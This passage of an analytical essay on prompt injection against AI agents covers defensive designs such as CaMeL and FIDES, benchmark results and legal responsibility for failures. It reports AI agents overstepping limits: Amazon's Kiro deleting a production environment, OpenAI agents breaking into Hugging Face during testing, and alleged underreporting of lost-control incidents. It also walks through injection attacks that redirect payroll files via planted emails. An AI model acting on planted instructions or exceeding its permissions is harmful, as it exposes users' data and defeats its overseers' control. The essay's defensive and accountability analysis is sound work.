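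Willison agrees that the automated check is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could catch a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as a routine download. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Because the automated check makes errors, a deployer who uses it still needs spending limits and narrow permissions.

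### The steps that the NCSC recommends

David C groups his advice for the NCSC into four steps.

1. **Awareness.** Developers, security teams and the managers who own the risk need to know that some of it will remain, whatever product they buy.
2. **Secure design.** Safeguards that do not rely on a language model should limit what the system can do.
3. **Making attacks harder.** Marking outside text as data is one way to do this. Blocking known phrases is a poor one, because attackers have endless ways to rephrase an instruction. He also warns against any product that claims it can "stop" prompt injection.
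4. **Monitoring.** Deployers should log enough to recognize suspicious activity, perhaps including the model's full input and output. Failed tool requests deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack.

David C puts awareness first so that the people who build the system understand why they need a safer design. NIOSH ranks training low, but it is judging training as a substitute for a safer workplace.

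The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including the NCSC, are more restrictive. They would use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, start them with little access, and expand it only as continued evaluation justifies this. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since dropping the task eliminates its risk. An assistant that can open payroll files would not meet their standard. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC issued interim advice that starts with the question of how much autonomy a system needs (*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, Infosecurity Magazine).

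### What the limits cost and what they leave open

Following this advice can remove much of what makes an agent useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. It turns off ChatGPT's agent mode and deep research, prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, which may be out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing these copies sends no live requests outside the company's network. OpenAI doesn't consider the setting necessary for most users. On personal accounts, users can turn it off for a single chat, so the protection depends partly on their judgment.

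Other controls have less visible drawbacks. Under the $50 limit, a customer owed $80 has to wait for a human. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure it for each new capability. These burdens create pressure to widen the permissions again, so an employer should prefer restrictions that remove what the task never needed.

Attackers can do harm without exceeding any limit. If the limit is 20 refunds a day, they can still collect 20 false ones. If the payroll assistant can send mail only to colleagues, a stranger's message might lead it to forward a fraudulent link to the finance department, where people would trust it more because it came from a colleague's assistant. An assistant that can only read can still mislead its user, and OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can make ChatGPT's answers wrong even in Lockdown Mode.

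Permissions and limits determine which actions an agent can take, but a stranger's text can still influence which of those it chooses. To prevent that, developers have to change how the agent works, for example by separating task planning from reading outside text.

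## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

The developers of several newer designs assume that injected text will sometimes fool a model, so they build the surrounding software to keep a fooled model from deciding what happens next. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe the common principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their designs restricts what the agent can do.

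### Planning before reading

In the plan-then-execute design, the model lists the tool calls it will need before it reads anything from outside, and the software refuses all others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A planted calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email, because the model writes that after reading the calendar.

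This design would have stopped the payroll leak. A plan for summarizing an inbox includes only fetching the messages and producing a summary, so the software would have blocked the search for the payroll file, even if the agent still had its unnecessary permissions.

Planning the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text protects less when the task itself requires a dangerous tool. If an employee asks the assistant to mail a file to somebody, the plan includes sending mail, and a stranger's text may then influence what goes out. Some tasks also can't be planned in advance. To complete everything on a to-do list, an agent has to read the list before it can choose its tools.

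### A second model that only reads

Willison proposed a stricter separation in April 2023, as he recalls in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A planning model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A separate reading model processes that text and has no tools. When the reading model summarizes an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a name such as "$email-summary-1". The planning model can then use that name to have the software display the summary, without receiving its contents.

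Even if the stranger's hidden passage fooled the reading model, that model couldn't find or send a file. Developers can limit the model's influence further by restricting its answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that collects a month's invoices. A separate reading model checks each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still get into the collection, but it can't affect how the assistant treats the other files.

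Researchers at Google DeepMind found a weakness in the two-model design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reading model has to extract the address, so someone who can plant text in the notes may get it to return a different one. The assistant would then follow the right plan but send the document to the wrong person.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

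*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's defense, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). The planning model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to the values in the program. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

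The program for the original inbox summary would contain no send command, so the plan alone would prevent the leak. The tags matter if the employee makes a riskier request.

1. The employee asks the assistant to send the payroll file to the company's accountant, whose address is in this morning's mail.
2. The planning model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a program:

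```
messages = get_unread_messages()
address = ask_reading_model("Find the accountant's address", messages)
payroll = get_file("payroll")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=payroll)
```

3. The interpreter fetches the messages. One is from the stranger and contains a planted passage with a false address for the accountant. The reading model falls for it and returns the stranger's address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted because it came from outside mail. The payroll file's tag lists the people who may read it, including the accountant.
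5. The interpreter runs the employer's policy for the mail tool. The policy requires that the address come from a trusted source, such as the company's contact list, or belong to someone who may read the attachment. The stranger's address meets neither condition.
6. The interpreter does not send the file. Depending on the policy, it either stops there or shows the employee the address and asks for a decision.

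The attacker fooled a model here, and no part of the system detected the attack. The block depended only on where the address came from and who was allowed to read the file, so the interpreter can't distinguish a genuine address from a fake one. If the accountant really had changed her address and told the company by email, the policy would block the new address too until somebody added it to the list.

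The assistant also did most of its work before the policy stopped it. Nikolaou and colleagues have extended CaMeL to check a program before it runs, by modeling the paths it could take and testing the rules against all of them. In this case the check would find that the recipient's address comes from outside mail, and the planning model could rewrite the program to use the contact list instead. The check may reject some safe programs because it simplifies how loops behave.

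### Labels on everything an agent reads

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique that dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use it in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people who may read it. When an agent combines data *x* and *y* into *z*, the software works out the new labels:

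- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted.
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), so only people who may read both sources may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an assistant to handle some unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't authorized to see them. If the assistant writes a reply after reading both emails, only people allowed to read both may read the reply. Here that is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software will not send the reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the software could send it without approval.

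Before each action, the software checks the labels, mainly against two rules. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is one of its permitted readers. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, think these two rules are enough for most practical purposes. For tools that send data out, they accept a call that satisfies either rule, so a user can still deliberately share a file with someone who isn't already a permitted reader.

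FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planning model chooses one action at a time and can see trusted results as they arrive. The software stores untrusted results and shows the planning model only their names. If the model opens one, the software treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions from then on. The planning model can also send the reading model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can then influence only the yes-or-no answer, which is too short to carry an instruction but could still do harm if it decides whether the agent makes a payment.

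### A false fact that passes every check

Suppose the employee again asks only for a summary of the inbox. This time the stranger's message looks like a notice from the payroll provider and falsely says that payday has moved to next week. CaMeL's program fetches the messages, has the reading model summarize them, and displays the result. The interpreter tags the summary as untrusted, but the policy lets the assistant show untrusted text to the employee because showing the summary is the whole task. The employee reads that payday has moved and may tell colleagues.

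Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could also get the reading model to return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require that every input to a message be trusted, but then the assistant could never send anyone a summary of outside mail. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a similar case from a test of a related design. A user asked an agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained a planted recommendation for another hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the test counted this as a successful attack.

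The labels could still help in such cases. The software records which statements came from outside, so it could show the sender next to each item in the summary and give the employee a reason to check the news about payday.

False information can also affect an agent's actions if the plan has branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so its plan has to cover many possible situations. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for the office-type tasks on which researchers usually test CaMeL. An attacker can't add a branch, but can make the screen look as if a different one applies. For example, a fake version of a routine pop-up could lead the agent to a malicious site.

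### Test results and costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) contained 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, and a later version has 949 security cases. In each security case, the data that the agent reads during an ordinary task includes an instruction to pursue an attacker's goal. Testers measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how often it achieves the attacker's goal. The standard attacks do not adapt to the defense.

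*Can CaMeLs Talk?* by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (October 2026) reports the latest results for CaMeL. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran CaMeL in each agent without data policies, so only the fixed plans provided protection.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately is not enough. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent summarized job applications from a database and put the summary into its request to a second agent, which could send messages. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction that somebody had planted in the database therefore reached its planning model, which added a step to email an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this with multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass instructions and outside data to one another separately.

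| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for two of the older models, but the newest ones resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune to attacks that adapt. Because recent models have little room to improve against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the main reason to use CaMeL with them is its guarantee.

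Agents complete fewer tasks under this guarantee. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Other tests found a larger loss of performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's rival design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let four attacks through. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, but *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defenses against adaptive attacks and reduced task completion the most on four of five models. On screen-based tasks, Foerster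 and colleagues' version of CaMeL kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

Costa and colleagues' results help explain the lost tasks. With GPT-4o, an older model, an undefended agent carried out 152 attacks, while an agent using FIDES with its policy checks carried out none. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 75 to 59 percent in the office workspace, but from 98.8 to 52.5 percent in the bank. The agent has to base its actions on what it reads in 44 percent of the banking tasks, compared with 5 percent of the workspace tasks. Many banking tasks consist of reading a file and following its instructions. A system that prevents outside text from determining the agent's actions has to block some of these tasks, even when the text is harmless. Other failures were the model's own mistakes, such as confusing the names of hidden values, and a stronger model made fewer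 of them.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair, because a careful deployer would make an undefended agent ask for approval before every consequential action. They therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using the model o3-mini could complete without approval. The undefended agent completed 24.3 percent and FIDES 50.1 percent. Prudentia, their improved version of FIDES, which gives the planning model information about the labels and rules, completed 59.1 percent. Completing more tasks without approval is an advantage because people readily approve dangerous commands after dozens of prompts.

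Prudentia also lets a user vouch for an entire email, so an email that calls for ten actions needs one decision instead of ten. But if the email contains hidden text that the user doesn't notice, vouching for it removes the protection.

These designs also take time to run. *ToolFence* (2026) describes CaMeL as significantly slower than lighter defenses, because the planning model has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it after errors, and call the reading model whenever untrusted text needs processing.

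### What the designs guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a tool call that the plan did not provide for. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical version for labeled data: changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. Unlike a low attack success rate, this kind of guarantee does not weaken when an attacker sends a thousand messages or finds better wording. But it depends on several assumptions:

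- The user's request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. An attacker who can write to a tool's description can get around the protection.
- The labels are correct.
- The policies forbid the actions that would do harm.
- The interpreter has no flaw that an attacker can exploit.

Cline's issue-sorting workflow would have violated the first assumption, because a planning model would have read each stranger's issue title as part of a trusted request. Cline would have had to keep the titles out of that request before CaMeL could help.

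The guarantee also doesn't cover a planning model that misunderstands its user. Costa and colleagues point out that even with the guarantee, someone who can see which tools an agent calls and in what order may be able to infer something about the private data behind those choices.

Willison quotes Google DeepMind's researchers conceding that users have to write and maintain the policies, and he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security rules. In a company, the administrators who set the agent's permissions are better placed to manage the policies, with help from the tool makers. The work is considerable. To connect a new set of tools to Microsoft's experimental software, a developer has to specify the format of each tool's output, write a function that works out the labels, and write or choose a policy. A gap in a policy is a latent condition, like an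 unnecessary permission.

### Deriving the rules from a hazard analysis

STPA, the hazard analysis based on Leveson's model, can help administrators decide which rules they need. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's coworkers. The example involves no attacker, so a filter for injected text would not have helped.

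1. The analysts list the people whom the agent affects, here the user and the others at the meeting.
2. They ask what each of them values and turn it into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information.
3. They work out which actions could cause the loss, such as putting private details in an email.
4. They write a requirement. Emails about a change must leave out private information unless the user authorizes it.
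5. They turn the requirement into a rule that software can check from labels. Event details are private to people who are not attending, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient.

The others at the meeting value prompt notice, so a rule requires the agent to email each attendee immediately after every change to an event.

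Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four groups, depending on whether the software should block something, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user first. An investigator who has analyzed the payroll leak with STPA-Sec already has the loss and the dangerous action. The rules might then look like this:

| Group | Rule for the payroll assistant |
|---|---|
| Block | Sending payroll data to anyone who is not allowed to read it |
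| Require | After every message the assistant sends, a notice to the employee with the recipient and attachment |
| Allow | Fetching and summarizing the inbox |
| Ask first | Sending any other company file to an unfamiliar address |

The required notice addresses the employee's lack of feedback. It would not have stopped the message, but the company would have found out the same morning.

Doshi and colleagues tested their calendar rules on a formal model of the agent, using software that checks every sequence of steps up to a certain length. Without the rules, the software quickly found ways for private data to leak. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. As of January 2026, however, they had not built the software to enforce such rules on a working agent. The method can also miss a loss that none of the analysts thinks of.

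The rules depend on reliable labels, which Doshi and colleagues want tool makers to provide. They propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that every tool must declare what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. The standard currently has only optional hints.

### Use in products

Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform uses a related design by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Before an agent's proposed tool calls run, the design checks them against the user's intent and plain-language rules. Such rules are easier for a deployer to write than CaMeL's policies, but if a language model interprets them, an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

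In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES, a label-based control system, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on support for FIDES in the command-line version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but that support so far has rules only for selected GitHub tools. GitHub's tool server can now label content from public repositories as untrusted.

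Both the Agent Framework and Copilot features are experimental, and developers have to switch them on. Agent Framework treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and its data as public, so a developer who forgot to label the tool that fetches email would get no protection from the text it brings in. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead.

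## Who answers for a system failure

Suppose a payroll file leaks because a programmer forgot to label the mail tool, an administrator kept the default setting, and a vendor had chosen that default. A report that treats the leak as a system failure would name all three. Critics object that when a report divides responsibility among several people, nobody has to answer for the failure. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

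A company can try to avoid responsibility by saying "the system failed" as easily as by saying "the agent failed". But establishing what caused an incident does not settle who is to blame, who owes an explanation, or who has to pay.

### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

- **Cause** is a matter of fact. Something is a cause of the leak if the leak would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without it.
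- **Blame** is a judgment that somebody acted wrongly and could have acted otherwise.
- **Accountability** is a duty to explain what happened and help put it right. It comes with a role, so people can have it without having done anything wrong.
- **Legal liability** is what a court or regulator can impose. It doesn't always require blame. An employer is often liable for an employee's carelessness even if it chose and supervised that employee well.

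All the parties to the original payroll leak contributed to it, but their positions differ on the other three questions.

| Party | Blame | Accountability | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Clear | Cannot be enforced until somebody finds them | Criminal and civil |
| Model | Doubtful that the idea applies | None | None, because it is not a legal person |
| Employee | None for asking for a summary | Reporting what they saw | Very unlikely |
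| Administrator | Depends on what they knew | Explaining the permissions | Usually passes to the employer |
| Employer | Strong if it ignored warnings | Telling staff and limiting the damage | The most obvious defendant |
| Tool maker | Depends on what it knew about the missing confirmation | Fixing the default | Depends on contracts and product law |
| Developer | Strong if it hid a known weakness | Disclosing failure rates and improving the model | Depends on contracts and product law |

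The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot predict what the machines will do and so cannot fairly answer for it. The gap is a serious problem when a machine fails in a way nobody had imagined, but public warnings had made the kind of attack behind the payroll leak foreseeable.

### Just culture

Most safety scientists who favor the system approach do not want to abolish blame. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason described a "just culture", in which people trust that they can report honest mistakes safely but also know which conduct is unacceptable. He separates the two with a series of questions:

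1. Did the person intend the harm?
2. Had they taken alcohol or drugs?
3. Did they knowingly break a safety rule, and was that rule workable?
4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same (the substitution test)?
5. Do they have a history of unsafe acts?

An administrator who connected the payroll folder so that staff could ask about their own pay would probably be blameless if no rule prohibited it. If a clear and workable policy did prohibit it and the administrator ignored the policy to save time, they would deserve some blame. If the policy required a security review but managers had assigned nobody to do reviews, the managers would deserve most of the blame.

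In *Just Culture* (2007), Dekker argues that nothing in an act itself marks it as an honest mistake or negligence, so the harder question is who should draw the line. An employer that judges its own administrator has an interest in the answer. In later work, Dekker recommends first asking who was hurt, what they need, and whose obligation it is to provide it. The payroll staff would need prompt notice and help against fraud, whoever was at fault.

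Dekker was less compromising in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*. After the ValuJet crash, an *Aviation Week* editor defended prosecuting the maintenance workers, arguing that people need some fear of the consequences of bad work. Dekker replied that fear stops bad news from reaching the boss, and that punishing and learning are mutually exclusive. He pointed to airlines that don't ask pilots hostile questions after they abandon a landing. That example supports protecting people who take a safe option or report a problem, but it doesn't show that punishment always prevents an organization from learning.

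### The dispute over "no blame" in medicine

Hospitals adopted "no blame" as a slogan around 2000, after decades of treating errors as personal failings. In 2009 the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals had taken the idea too far. Their main example was hand washing. Clinicians knew that it prevents infections, and hospitals had installed dispensers and run campaigns, yet many clinicians often skipped it. Wachter and Pronovost thought that at some point skipping it stops being a system problem. They suggested penalties for persistent offenders, such as a week's suspension from patient care.

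They set conditions first. The problem must be important, and the evidence for the precaution must be strong. Staff must know what the hospital expects, the hospital must have made compliance as easy as it can, and the audits must be fair.

Defenders of the system approach have two replies. The first is that people often skip precautions for reasons a penalty doesn't address, such as a heavy workload or a dispenser in the wrong place. The second comes from Dekker and Leveson, who wrote in *The systems approach to medicine* (2015) that the approach examines how people and their surroundings interact, and that looking for explanations outside individual people misunderstands it. On that reading, Wachter and Pronovost were criticizing a slogan rather than the approach itself, although hospitals had in fact been using the slogan.

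Their conditions also work well for people who deploy agents. Removing a send permission that an inbox assistant doesn't need is a bit like washing hands, because the precaution is easy and the reason for it is well known. An administrator who never received guidance, or whose product made the setting hard to find, has a good excuse for leaving the permission on, but a company that knew about the danger and could have changed the setting in minutes does not. Cline's failure to answer a vulnerability report for 39 days is closer to the second case.

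### Do the reasons against blame apply to a model?

Safety scientists give two main practical reasons for avoiding blame: it makes people hide their mistakes, and it ends investigations too early.

Blaming a model can certainly end an investigation early, because nobody inside the company has much reason to contest the finding.

A model has no career to protect, so there is little reason to think a critical incident report will deter it from disclosing attacks. Corrective training can still make a model report fewer attacks, as it did with SecAlign. But the people who hold the logs are the most likely to hide something. An administrator may be slow to hand over the permission history, and a developer may prefer not to publish how often its model fails.

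*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares nine safety-critical industries and finds that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability. A company will not volunteer a report to an agency that may fine it for the contents. American aviation deals with this by having the Federal Aviation Administration regulate airlines while NASA, which has no power over them, runs the voluntary reporting system and can keep reporters anonymous. Wei and Heim call NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary systems of this kind.

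Manipulated agents are an awkward case for any such system. Wei and Heim separate safety incidents, in which an AI system harms outsiders, from security incidents, in which outsiders compromise the system. The payroll leak is both. Publishing the details of a safety hazard helps others avoid it, but publishing a working injection also helps attackers. A sensible report would describe the permissions in full but withhold the stranger's text.

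### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another way responsibility can be misplaced. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in which a misleading indicator light contributed to the operators' mistakes. In the payroll case, an employee who clicked "yes" on the fortieth approval request of the morning would be in this position.

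The nearest human may also have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and supervised its drivers badly. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. Elish's idea fits the decision to charge only the driver better than it fits the driver's conduct.

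### Amazon and "user error"

Amazon has twice named user error as the cause of an incident linked to an AI tool. Neither case involved an attacker, but both raise the question of who counts as the user.

In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. According to GeekWire, four sources told the Financial Times about a 13-hour interruption. They said that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that, according to the newspaper, the agent had the same permissions as a human worker, but its changes did not go through the approval normally required for a human's.

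Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same misconfigured role could have led to the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. The company also stressed that the event was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. It said the newspaper's claim of a second AI-related outage at the cloud division was false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

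Much of Amazon's explanation fits the system approach. Amazon identified a condition, excessive access, that would have been dangerous with or without AI. It also responded with a system change, making peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon would have had less reason to change the procedure for everyone if one person's slip had been the only cause.

The phrase "user error" is harder to defend. It doesn't identify who configured the role or who decided, perhaps a manager, that an agent could make such changes without a second person's approval. "Not AI" also goes too far. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that no person did. Amazon told the Financial Times that the agent's involvement was a coincidence. That depends on how often an engineer with the same access would have deleted the environment, and Amazon has published nothing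 that would show this. Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, so it had a commercial reason to say the product wasn't at fault.

Elish's concept applies only partly here. Amazon named no engineer, and there is no public sign that it punished one. Still, readers of its statement would picture a careless user, though the same facts support faulting the company's own controls.

The second case, from March 2026, concerned Amazon's retail site. Fortune (2026), citing the company's blog post, reported that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause unrelated to AI but conceded that "our systems allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact". This statement is better than the one about Kiro because Amazon admits that the damage should have stopped earlier. The case is also closer to a crumple zone, because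 the engineer acted last, after somebody had left the wiki out of date and the tool had passed on its contents as advice.

### "The AI did it"

A deployer can also blame the agent itself. In 2024 Air Canada went before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia because its website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this a remarkable submission and ordered Air Canada to pay.

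Blaming an incident on "user error" protects the product from criticism, while saying "the AI did it" protects whoever deployed it. Both explanations draw attention away from the decision to give that particular agent the access it had. A company that makes and deploys its own agent could use either one, depending on whether it was answering to customers or a court.

Sellers may also leave responsibility with their customers. Mick McNeil, whose startup Deliverance AI sells agent controls to banks, says no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). The company's position that banks stay accountable suits a vendor, but it is reasonable as long as the vendor is candid about the limits and the bank really controls the permissions.

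### Reporting duties in Europe and California

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident, normally within 15 days, and investigate it. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule protects the evidence needed for a replay. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has moved to postpone until December 2027 or later. Even then, an ordinary inbox assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

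Since August 2025, the other duty has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers that follow a voluntary code of practice also provide a root-cause analysis that includes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed, so they can't report only that the model made a mistake.

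For the payroll leak, older data protection law matters more. An employer in the EU normally has 72 hours after learning of a leak to notify the regulator, and must tell staff if the risk to them is high. Staff can claim compensation. In a 2023 case about hacked Bulgarian tax records, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organization does not escape liability merely because criminals obtained the data. It must prove that its security was appropriate, which would be difficult for an employer that let a mail summarizer send out payroll files.

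California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. State officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

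Since January 1, 2026, another California law, AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), has prevented anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil suit by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The provision is narrow because the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defendants can dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that other people or companies share the fault. In a California suit over the payroll leak, the employer could not defend itself by arguing that the assistant had acted on its own. It could argue that the stranger's attack was unforeseeable, though years of public warnings would weaken that argument. It could also argue that the tool maker should have required confirmation,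 or that the developer had overstated the model's resistance. The court would then divide responsibility among people and companies, much as a good system report does.

Foreseeability may be easier to prove to a jury than it should be. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy, a consultant at Verdict Insight Partners, expects jurors to treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Jurors know the outcome, so they are as prone to hindsight bias as accident investigators. A deployer's best protection is a record, made before the incident, of which risks it considered and why it chose its controls.

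### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the story of "rogue" AI. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, with protections removed, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. No outsider had manipulated these agents, but the state's theory could matter in cases where someone did.

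This accusation is based on a system explanation. The state identifies the conditions that led to the failure and names OpenAI as the company that controlled them, so it still has a defendant even if the system failed. It also alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger and misled the public about its precautions, which a safety investigation would not need to establish.

The state relies on two older bodies of law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to end the practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. AB 316 could matter if OpenAI tried to blame the agents' autonomy, though it does not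 create a ground for suing.

OpenAI answers that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objects that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This objection resembles the substitution test, which is weaker for companies than for individuals because a leading company can change how it tests models, while a nurse cannot change how hospitals work. American courts have long been wary of the argument. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied them.

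The case also shows how hard it is to combine punishment with learning. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it publicly disclosed only 27 incidents and refused to provide details of the rest. OpenAI describes its efforts as transparent, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. If they are true, other developers and the companies that use their agents are missing most of the record they could learn from. But the state is also using OpenAI's admissions and past safety promises against it, and lawyers at other companies may conclude that admitting and promising less is safer. A separate, confidential channel like NASA's could reduce that risk for near-miss reports, while leaving the state free to sue over serious harm.
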